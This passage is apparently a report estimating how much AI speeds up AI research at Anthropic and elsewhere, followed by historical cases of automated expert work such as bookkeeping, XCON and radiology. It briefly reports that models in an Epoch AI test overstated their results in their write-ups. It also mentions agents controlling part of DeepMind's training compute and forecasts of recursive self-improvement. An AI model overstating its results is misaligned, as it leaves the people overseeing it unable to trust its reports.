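In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate what 8 times as much code implies for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output. An uplift of 3 means AI is as useful to the company as having all its researchers do everything three times faster, including reading, thinking and talking to each other. That is worth more than having three times as many researchers.

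Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, and assumes that AI speeds up only the coding. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, the uplift is

U = M^b

where M is the increase in code and b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and b = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or 2.83.

At other elasticities, Kwa uses the same gain formula as the growth models, in which the uplift depends on b, on the elasticity s, and on g, which is how much faster coding has become. Anthropic hasn't published g. But M depends on g and on how much time people now spend coding, and if they divide their time sensibly, that gives

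M = g^s / U^(s−1)

Setting M to 8 leaves only one possible g and one possible U for each elasticity.

| Elasticity | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel out. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, people will write 8 times as much code only if coding has become extremely quick, which leaves them a lot of time for everything else. If code can easily replace other work, people spend nearly all day coding, so a much smaller speed-up can explain the same amount of code.

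This works only because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), where the two effects are equally strong. If Anthropic's engineers had merged 50 times as much code, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 13.5 at an elasticity of 2.

The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he acknowledges that a more thorough analysis should vary it. Eight times as much code implies an uplift of 1.87 if coding took 30% of researchers' time before AI, and 4.29 if it took 70%.

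Kwa also uses the figures to estimate the elasticity, which matters for the growth models because nobody has measured it for digital workers. At an elasticity of 0, the amount of code could at most double, since each piece of code would need a fixed amount of other work. Kwa considers it reasonable to believe that coding is less than 23 times faster and still takes more than 17% of people's time, which would put the elasticity at 0.5 or higher. But the argument fails if people write code that isn't worth their time, because they could then write eight times as much code even if useful code and other work had to grow in proportion.

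### How much of the code is useful?

AI models often write more lines of code than a person would for the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers did some tasks with AI and others without it, and Kwa estimates that they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task with AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code by the middle estimate of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase, which corresponds to an uplift of about 2.1.

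Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. By the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, code per person had reached 2.5 times its old level. Over the next two quarters it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level, even though the newer models didn't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced.

The extra code may also go mostly into work that matters less. Kwa tried a version of the model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, the model implies that low-stakes code is now 22.6 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster, for an uplift of 2.5. Across the splits Kwa finds plausible, the uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66. Allowing for wordiness as well lowers that range to between 1.84 and 2.08.

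Some code written with AI has almost no value. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The model already assumes that each extra line of code is worth less than the last, but it also assumes that people stop when they have something better to do. They may carry on because writing code with an AI agent can be fun.

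Kwa's central guess is an uplift of about 2.5. METR's Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into one measure. Rush suggests that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing closer to 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6.

The formula may overstate the uplift, as Demirer and colleagues' data on GitHub developers suggest. The developers' code output increased 17-fold, while their releases increased 1.3-fold. If coding had taken half of their time, the formula would imply an uplift of 4.1, far above the increase in releases, even allowing for the larger size of each release.

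The figure could also be too low, because Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code, while Anthropic's researchers also use it to search the literature and interpret results. If AI made that other work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### From researcher uplift to better models

Researchers who work 2.8 times faster don't improve algorithms 2.8 times faster, because they also need computing power for experiments. Greenblatt's rough formula for this is

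pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

where labour is the researcher uplift and computing is the increase in computing power for experiments. If both double, progress goes twice as fast. If only labour increases, by a factor of 2.83, progress goes 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast.

Kwa stops at this figure, which covers only better algorithms. Greenblatt attributes about a third of the improvement in models to training them with more computing power. Eight times as much code would therefore make a company's models improve about 1.5 times as fast as in an earlier period (2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3), which is an exponent of 0.2.

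Greenblatt is unsure of the weights. He considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, and the choice makes a large difference.

| Weight on labour | Pace with an uplift of 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess in April) | Pace with an uplift of 2.83 (Kwa's formula) | Pace with an uplift of 4 (Anthropic's poll) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.24 | 1.34 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.76 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 1.71 | 2.09 |

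Estimates of this step differ even more than the table suggests. Greenblatt calculates that an uplift of about 5.3 would double the pace of progress, and puts the equivalent figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around 8. Anthropic wrote in April that doubling the pace would require roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which would be about 40 if it was referring to the fourfold figure from its poll. It has not published its method. Greenblatt is very sceptical of the claim and expects an uplift of 40 to do much more than double the pace.

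### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had a chance to measure the pace of progress more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but paid it nothing.

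Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

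With models from all developers included, the acceleration was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised a similar possibility in May, after Mythos Preview scored unusually well. Anthropic had been behind on the index and might only have caught up. It might also have trained that model with an unusually large amount of computing, which it couldn't keep doing at the same rate.

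METR's data help assess Todd's second explanation. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't account for the acceleration. METR also had results for unreleased Anthropic models, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that the data from public models alone could still reflect a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the usual rate.

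METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. This figure is the most important one for estimating the value of faster digital workers, and the hardest for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

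The assessment shows how much can depend on a company's wording. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

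### How well do the estimates agree?

If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's comparable estimate is 1.5. Kwa's figure of 1.77 is closer, but it covers only algorithmic research, while METR measured how fast the models improved for any reason. Kwa's estimate also describes the spring of 2026, while METR's covers the whole year to October, during which Anthropic's models got considerably better.

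Greenblatt's formula can also be used to calculate the researcher uplift needed to explain a given pace of progress. In each case in the table, AI is assumed to have caused 80% of the acceleration.

| METR's estimate of the pace | Pace due to AI | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 (bottom of the interval) | 1.40 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.72 | 3.8 |
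| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 2.44 | 8.1 |

Kwa's 2.8 falls within this range, so the estimates don't contradict each other. But almost any answer between 2 and 8 would also fit, so this does little to confirm that Kwa's calculation is right.

METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, argues that the uplift must be far higher. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, which would require algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Cotra gives labour and computing equal weight, so the uplift has to be the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9.

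Sustaining the faster pace takes even more, because faster researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner and each new one needs more work. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply the rest of the extra work. Cotra's best guess is an uplift of about 10, and informal reports from Anthropic staff put it at about 12.

Agreement with the staff is weak support, because self-reported gains like these have been too high before. Cotra's estimate differs from Kwa's mostly because Cotra allows for discoveries getting harder and attributes a larger acceleration to AI. If Cotra is right, either the uplift rose several-fold between spring and autumn or the spring figure was far too low. If Kwa is closer, something besides AI labour probably contributed more to the acceleration than METR thinks.

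### Google DeepMind and a test of invention

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a very different conclusion in October. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work while people remained involved. Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so Google was close to the leading companies even though, by its own account, AI had not sped up its research much.

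The difference between the two companies could be real, as DeepMind may have had weaker coding agents than Anthropic or reorganised its work less around them. The companies may also judge acceleration differently. DeepMind assessed itself, while METR examined Anthropic's data as an outsider.

In late November, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a more positive account. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that he attributed Gemini's recent gains to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. The article also reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop future models. A Chinese news item, 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), adds that he credited recursive self-improvement with the faster pace of Gemini releases and said that Google would not give up human oversight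 entirely.

Both accounts could be true if most of the change came after the October report, but Kavukcuoglu's remarks contain no measurement to compare with the report. "Recursive self-improvement" can also mean anything from agents that tidy up training code to agents that design the next model, and only some of this work would speed up research as a whole.

Epoch AI tested whether AI can do the hardest part of AI research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated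 their results.

Anthropic had found nearly the opposite in April. It had a group of Claude agents research how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, and measured progress on a scale from the weak model's own performance to that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers covered 23% of the distance in about a week. The agents covered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

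Epoch AI's test covers only one invention and doesn't rule out a large researcher uplift. If people keep supplying the ideas while AI does everything else, research can still go much faster, but only up to a limit. If having ideas and choosing between them took a fifth of researchers' time before AI, and other work couldn't replace it, the uplift could never exceed 5. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 5 would not quite double the pace of progress.

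### A forecast that moved in three months

METR's assessment strongly influenced the AI Futures Project. In August, the project's forecasters had judged that AI's effect on the speed of research was well behind the AI 2027 scenario. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that if AI made research 1.7 times as fast, its effect would be five months ahead of the scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

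They also now expect the superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers, sooner than they did before. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

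Lifland and colleagues compared several ways of predicting when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only runs that reach a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
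| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The similar dates are weaker evidence than they look, because most of these methods extend recent trends at a single company, and several depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's staff report. If those are too high, most of the predictions will be too early. The February date also comes from a small fraction of runs in a model that had just produced a large error. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that also had a pace of 1.2 in May, the model predicted a later date.

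AI research could not have changed as much between August and November as the forecast did. The biggest reason for the revision was METR's assessment, which mainly revealed what had already been happening inside Anthropic. In August, some of the people who follow the subject most closely were badly wrong about how fast AI research was moving at the time. That is a reason for caution about their new dates, which could be too early or too late.

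### Better models and economic output

If the pace of progress doubles, a model due in two years arrives in one. How much this adds to a customer's output depends on what the new model can do for them. Suppose each year of model improvement at the old pace lets a design firm produce 1% more. Doubling the pace would raise that yearly gain to about 2%, not double the firm's output, and only if the firm adopts each new model as quickly as before.

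The index also measures the kind of ability that customers may find hardest to turn into finished work. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks and is based partly on internal models that nobody outside Anthropic could buy. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. A game has clear rules and a clear goal, unlike much of the work at Epoch AI that models still couldn't take over.

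Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and employees come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Some of this may be temporary. Claude already checks every proposed code change at Anthropic, and the company calculated that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures on its website.

Steps that depend on the outside world are harder to speed up. Anthropic expects that even AI able to design its own successors wouldn't immediately change how factories produce goods or how markets work, because more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. But it thinks better AI could quickly lead to better robots and more productive clinical trials, which would speed up some of these slow steps. A drug company could use such a model to choose a promising molecule in an afternoon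 and design a smaller trial, but it would still have to wait for the patients' results before selling the drug.

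## Expert occupations whose main task was automated

Machines took over the main task of several expert jobs long before AI agents began writing code. Electronic computers calculated a shell's path about 2,400 times faster than a person with a desk calculator, and the job of calculating by hand disappeared. Spreadsheets could redo a budget perhaps 80 times faster than a person with paper, yet the United States has more accountants than it had before. In a Swedish trial, AI nearly halved the number of readings radiologists did in breast cancer screening, and radiologists are still in short supply. The size of the speed-up is a poor guide to what happened to jobs and pay, which depended more on what people still had to do and how much more of it customers wanted.

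### Calculating by hand

Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title. During the Second World War, nearly 200 women calculated the paths of shells for the US Army, which printed a table for each combination of gun and ammunition. A skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to calculate the path of a shell that spent 60 seconds in the air. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the Army unveiled in 1946, did the same calculation in 30 seconds.

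That comparison leaves out preparation time. For each new kind of problem, programmers had to set switches and plug in cables, which could take days. If this took 48 hours, a single path would have been quicker to calculate by hand. But a full table needed around 3,000 paths, or 60,000 hours of hand calculation. ENIAC could have finished them in 25 hours, or 73 with the preparation, which is a speed-up of about 820 times for the whole table.

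Hand calculation took another 15 to 20 years to disappear from the places that could most easily afford computers. Before John Glenn orbited the Earth in 1962, NASA still had the mathematician Katherine Johnson check the computer's figures with a desk calculator. Once machines did the work, output grew enormously and the price of a calculation fell sharply. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2007 that computing performance had improved on manual calculation by a factor of at least 1.7 trillion.

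The Army classed its human computers as "subprofessional" staff. One of them, Kay McNulty, started on $1,620 a year, or roughly $32,000 in today's money. She and five colleagues became ENIAC's first programmers. Some of NASA's human computers also learned to program, but we know much less about what the others later earned. Calculation had been nearly the whole job, so once a machine could do it, employers had little else to pay them for.

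### Bookkeepers, accountants and the spreadsheet

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. Before then, anyone who changed one assumption in a paper budget had to recalculate every figure that depended on it. Dan Bricklin, who created VisiCalc with Bob Frankston, said it cut 20 hours of work a week to 15 minutes for some people. That is 80 times faster, though Bricklin was describing his own product and the customers it helped most.

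Even for those customers, the productivity gain over a whole working week was far less than 80-fold. Someone who used to spend half of a 40-hour week recalculating could now do the same work in 20 and a quarter hours, just under twice as fast. Spreadsheets became ordinary office software within about a decade, and people used much of the saved time to try more versions of each budget, since an extra version now took almost no time. Some of those versions led to better decisions, and others were probably Cadillac tasks that no manager would have paid a clerk to do by hand.

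NPR's Planet Money reported in 2015 that the United States had lost about 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerks since 1980 but gained about 600,000 accountants. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) estimates a somewhat larger loss of clerks by 2018, and finds that the average pay of those who remained had risen by 39% after inflation. Spreadsheets can't be the only cause of these changes, because accounting packages and databases spread through the same offices over the same years.

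### Why two kinds of clerk fared differently

Autor and Thompson compare these clerks with stock and inventory clerks, who also did much routine work that computers could take over. Pay is hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
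| Average pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Average pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that computers took over the easy part of accounting clerks' work and the hard part of warehouse clerks' work. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving clerks to work out why two sets of figures disagreed. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so the job paid more and employed fewer people. In warehouses, scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and pricing that used to require training. Almost anyone could do the remaining counting and stocking, so more people took the job and its pay fell.

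The argument depends on one person having to do all the tasks in a job. If an employer could give the hard tasks to one person and the easy ones to another, automating the easy ones wouldn't change the first person's work. The effect of automating a task also depends on who is doing it. Proofreading is easy for a professor but is the skilled part of an editorial assistant's job, so the same software could help the professor and hurt the assistant.

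To test this on more than two jobs, Autor and Thompson compared government descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. To avoid judging each task individually, they rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words that tend to appear in one specialised field. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations), its pay rose by about 18%. Employment tended to fall where required expertise rose. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and occupations that gained tasks also gained jobs.

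Bookkeeping jobs may also have fallen because a company needs only so many ledgers, so it needed fewer clerks once they became more productive. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that a 1% fall in the price of an occupation's work makes customers buy over 1% more of it, but they acknowledge that the alternative is plausible. Employers' combined hourly wage bill for these clerks (the number of jobs multiplied by hourly pay) was about 5% lower in 2018 than in 1980, while the economy grew to more than two and a half times its size. Demand for bookkeeping may have stopped growing, or the extra spending may have gone to software.

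Saturated demand wouldn't by itself explain why pay rose. But average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if the worst-paid people leave, and the figures for whole occupations don't separate this effect from actual raises.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

In the 1980s, a computer program took over a narrower expert task at Digital Equipment Corporation, then a large American computer maker. Digital let customers choose from hundreds of parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and drew diagrams for the people who assembled the machine. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a Digital employee, describes this step as a bottleneck.

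According to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik's *Expert Systems* (1986), three attempts to automate the configuration of computer orders with ordinary software had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a program, first called R1 and later XCON, made up of hundreds of rules for what to do in particular situations. Under a typical rule, the program checked for panel space next if it was fitting a certain kind of module and the free slots had been identified.

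Nobody seems to have published how long a technical editor took to configure an order, so we can't calculate the task speed-up. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that the program initially needed about 2.5 minutes of computer time per order. In a test in late 1979, six experts checked its work on 50 orders. They spent eight hours on the first, two on the second and about one on each of the rest, so once practised, they still took over 20 times as long to check an order as the program took to configure it. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human editors didn't normally work out.

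A similar program at the telephone company AT&T shows why it matters what a reported time includes. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report that specifications prepared by hand took 7 to 14 days to reach the factory, and that the program could send them at the push of a button. Much of that time probably went to waiting or correcting invalid orders, so the total is a poor measure of how fast an engineer worked.

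Digital began using XCON in January 1980 and had it in all its US assembly plants within a year, but the program needed a lot of human help. Between May and December 1980, staff filed a problem report on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups, two of which were mistakes by people entering orders or reading the results, so faults in the program or its data affected roughly a quarter of orders. The technical editor for the VAX-11/780, the first computer model XCON handled, became the program's supervisor and checked its diagrams before anyone built from them.

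About a fifth of orders were missing parts, which XCON added automatically. But the plants couldn't add parts until they had asked the customer, and faster configuration didn't make customers answer any sooner. In the meantime, the plants wanted to assemble whatever they could, so McDermott and his colleagues had to change the program to also produce a diagram of the incomplete machine.

By 1986, XCON was configuring over 97% of orders for VAX-11 computers. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the total at 80,000 orders by then, with 95% to 98% accuracy. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that the program saved Digital $25 million a year. If the 80,000 orders were spread evenly over about six and a half years, the saving would be around $2,000 per order, or less if most came towards the end.

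A saving that large is unlikely to have come from editors' time. Bobrow and colleagues instead point out that customers paid only once their machines worked. An order with a missing cable could leave an expensive computer idle until the cable arrived. More consistent diagrams also let the factory adjust its assembly methods to suit them. XCON's greatest value may therefore have come from making fewer mistakes, and a program that worked a thousand times faster than people but made the same mistakes would have saved much less.

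Keeping XCON accurate was expensive because Digital's products kept changing. Developing it took more than 50 person-years, and Digital planned for 12 people to run it in the first year. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of such a system. Soloway (1987) reports in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. Digital eventually developed a new programming language to make the changes easier.

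Bobrow and colleagues write that the technical editors produced more and were happier, because XCON did the repetitive orders and left them the interesting problems. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, the editors' pay should have risen and their numbers fallen. We can't check this because it isn't clear how many editors Digital kept or what it paid them. XCON did create jobs for people who maintained its rules.

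### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that US radiology training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, or about 9% more after inflation. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

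The best evidence on how much AI helps with that part of the work comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the trial, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, and only those with high scores went to two radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this system or to the usual one.

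Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. If each mammogram would otherwise have been read twice, it was now read an average of 1.1 times. The same number of readings could therefore screen 1.8 times as many women. The saving came from skipping second readings. The figure measures the number of readings rather than the time they took, so it doesn't show that radiologists did each reading any faster.

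AI-supported screening also found 29% more cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, with no significant rise in false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference (6.1 against 5.1), which was not quite statistically significant.

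Finding more cancers helps patients only if some of those cancers would otherwise have caused harm. One way to check is to count the cancers diagnosed between screenings, after a mammogram that seemed clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show that AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did. AI-supported screening also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method.

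Radiologists elsewhere may see similar savings. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that reading workload fell 33.5% in Denmark, and says AI is already used in Hungary and some US clinics. Lund University says many Swedish regions have started to adopt it. Ten years after Hinton's forecast, the technology works well on this task and is still spreading.

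One reason radiologists still have plenty to do is that reading images is only part of their job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012 in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. If AI read every image instantly and the rest of the job stayed the same, a radiologist would work 1.56 times as fast. If AI instead cut reading time by MASAI's 44%, a radiologist would work 1.19 times as fast. A specialist who reads mammograms all day would gain more.

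Demand has also grown. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of AI in Germany, describes a shortage of radiologists and new guidelines that recommend screening younger and older women. If a programme that invited women aged 50 to 69 began inviting those aged 45 to 74, it would invite about 50% more women. Even with 44% fewer readings per woman, total readings would then fall by only 16%. Every extra cancer found also needs a biopsy and treatment, and radiologists do some of that work. Gommers told AJMC's *Change is Coming* that the time saved could go to other clinical tasks and might shorten waiting times for patients.

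### Translators and free translation

In late 2016, Google Translate switched to neural machine translation, which used a neural network to translate whole sentences, where older systems mostly combined translations of short phrases. A professional translates perhaps 2,500 words in a day, and a machine can draft the same text in seconds, thousands of times faster. But a client who wants to publish the draft usually needs someone to correct it.

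Better machine drafts save translators more time than faster ones would. In a 2024 experiment by Ali Merali, 300 professional translators worked with language models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model reduced the time they took by 12.3%. At that rate, a model trained with a thousand times as much computing would cut their time by about a third, regardless of how quickly it produced drafts.

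Translation output soared, mostly outside the profession. In 2016 Google said that its service was translating more than 100 billion words a day, enough work for 40 million professional translators. The service was free, though, so much of this was probably text that nobody would have paid a professional to translate, such as menus and forum posts.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of interpreters and translators in the United States rose from about 51,000 in 2008 to 76,000 in 2018, but only to about 78,000 by 2023. Those figures include people who interpret speech, whose work is less affected by text translation. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared parts of the United States with higher and lower use of Google Translate, and estimated in 2025 that the tool had prevented about 28,000 translation jobs from being created since 2010. Places that use it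 more may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

Translators' pay seems to be under pressure. Agencies often pay less for correcting a machine's draft than for translating from scratch. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income. These figures may not represent all translators, because those with a complaint may have been more likely to answer and many of the union's members translate books.

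### Testing the theory on the five cases

| Occupation | Task speed-up | Time to spread | Output | Price | Jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human computers | 2,400 times for one path | 15 to 20 years | Enormous growth | Collapsed | Disappeared | Unclear |
| Bookkeeping clerks | Up to 80 times for recalculating | About 10 years | More versions of each budget | Almost nothing for an extra version | Down 32%, 1980 to 2018 | Up 39% |
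| Digital's technical editors | Unclear | 1 year to reach all US plants | 80,000 orders by 1986 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Radiologists | 1.8 times as many women per reading | Under way after 10 years | 29% more cancers found in MASAI | Unclear | Shortages | Up 9% in the US, 2015 to 2025 |
| Translators | Thousands of times for a draft, far less with editing | A few years | Billions of words a day | Free for casual use | Little growth in the US since 2018 | Down for many, by their own account |

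Autor and Thompson's theory explains the bookkeepers well, but accounting clerks are their leading example, so the bookkeepers aren't an independent test of it. The theory explains little about people who calculated by hand, because it concerns the value of the work that remains after automation, and almost none of theirs remained. Their case fits the older view that an occupation loses jobs when it loses its tasks.

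Radiologists are harder to classify. Diagnosing from images is an expert task, and Autor and Thompson predict that doctors' pay may fall once AI can make complex diagnoses, but so far radiologists' pay has risen. The rise would fit their theory if the work removed in MASAI, which was only second readings of low-risk mammograms, was an easy part of the job. But this is a test of the theory only if we decide which tasks are easy before looking at pay, because otherwise any change in pay could be made to fit.

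One can argue either way about translators too. If writing a first draft was the hard part, machines have let less skilled people into the job, which would explain falling rates, but if the hard part is noticing a subtle mistake in a fluent draft, rates should have risen. The study of 303 occupations is better evidence than these stories because it scored tasks by their vocabulary, without reference to pay.

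The theory also assumes that people can enter a job once it becomes easier. A nurse with good diagnostic software can't do a radiologist's work if the law reserves it for doctors. Radiologists' high pay may result as much from licensing and the number of training places as from the tasks that AI hasn't automated.

### Survivors and vanished jobs

These five cases aren't a random sample. Radiologists are a popular example because Hinton's forecast failed publicly, and a forecast of job losses that came true would attract less interest. XCON is famous because it worked, and according to Time, it was for several years the only expert system in commercial use that companies could judge the technology by. Programs that never left the laboratory and occupations too small for anyone to write about aren't available for comparison.

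Even in the cases with good data, other things changed at the same time. US bookkeeping jobs fell over 38 years in which companies also moved work abroad. Compaq bought Digital in 1998, which put the jobs of Digital's technical editors at risk however well XCON worked.

The bigger difficulty is that each earlier machine did one kind of task. Spreadsheets couldn't discuss a budget with a client, so accountants still did that work. Autor and Thompson argue that modern AI differs because it learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. XCON's developers had to extract every rule from an expert, while a language model can learn skills that no expert could put into words. The same system might draft a translation, correct it and answer the client's questions about it.

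If AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks, a job that first became more valuable could later disappear. Autor and Thompson give the example of chess, where teams of people and computers briefly beat either alone, until computers improved and human help no longer made a difference. They also expect AI to take routine work from senior engineers, who may earn more, and to take from junior engineers the basic programming that employers used to pay them for. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

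Jobs and pay are also poor measures of what a technology produces. Counting only the people employed to calculate would show an industry collapsing, even though the amount of calculation grew more than it ever had. Valuing today's calculations at what the Army once paid for them would be just as misleading, because computers now do billions of them to draw a single frame of a video game.

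## Research fields where one step became much faster

A research field's output is easier to count than a machine's effect on jobs or pay. Between 1950 and 2010, several laboratory steps in drug research became far faster, one of them by a factor of more than a billion, but the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about 80-fold. Chip designers gained much more from better software, because they could test a design on a computer before paying to manufacture it. In 2026, AI began to prove theorems faster than mathematicians could read the proofs.

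### Faster screening, fewer drugs per dollar

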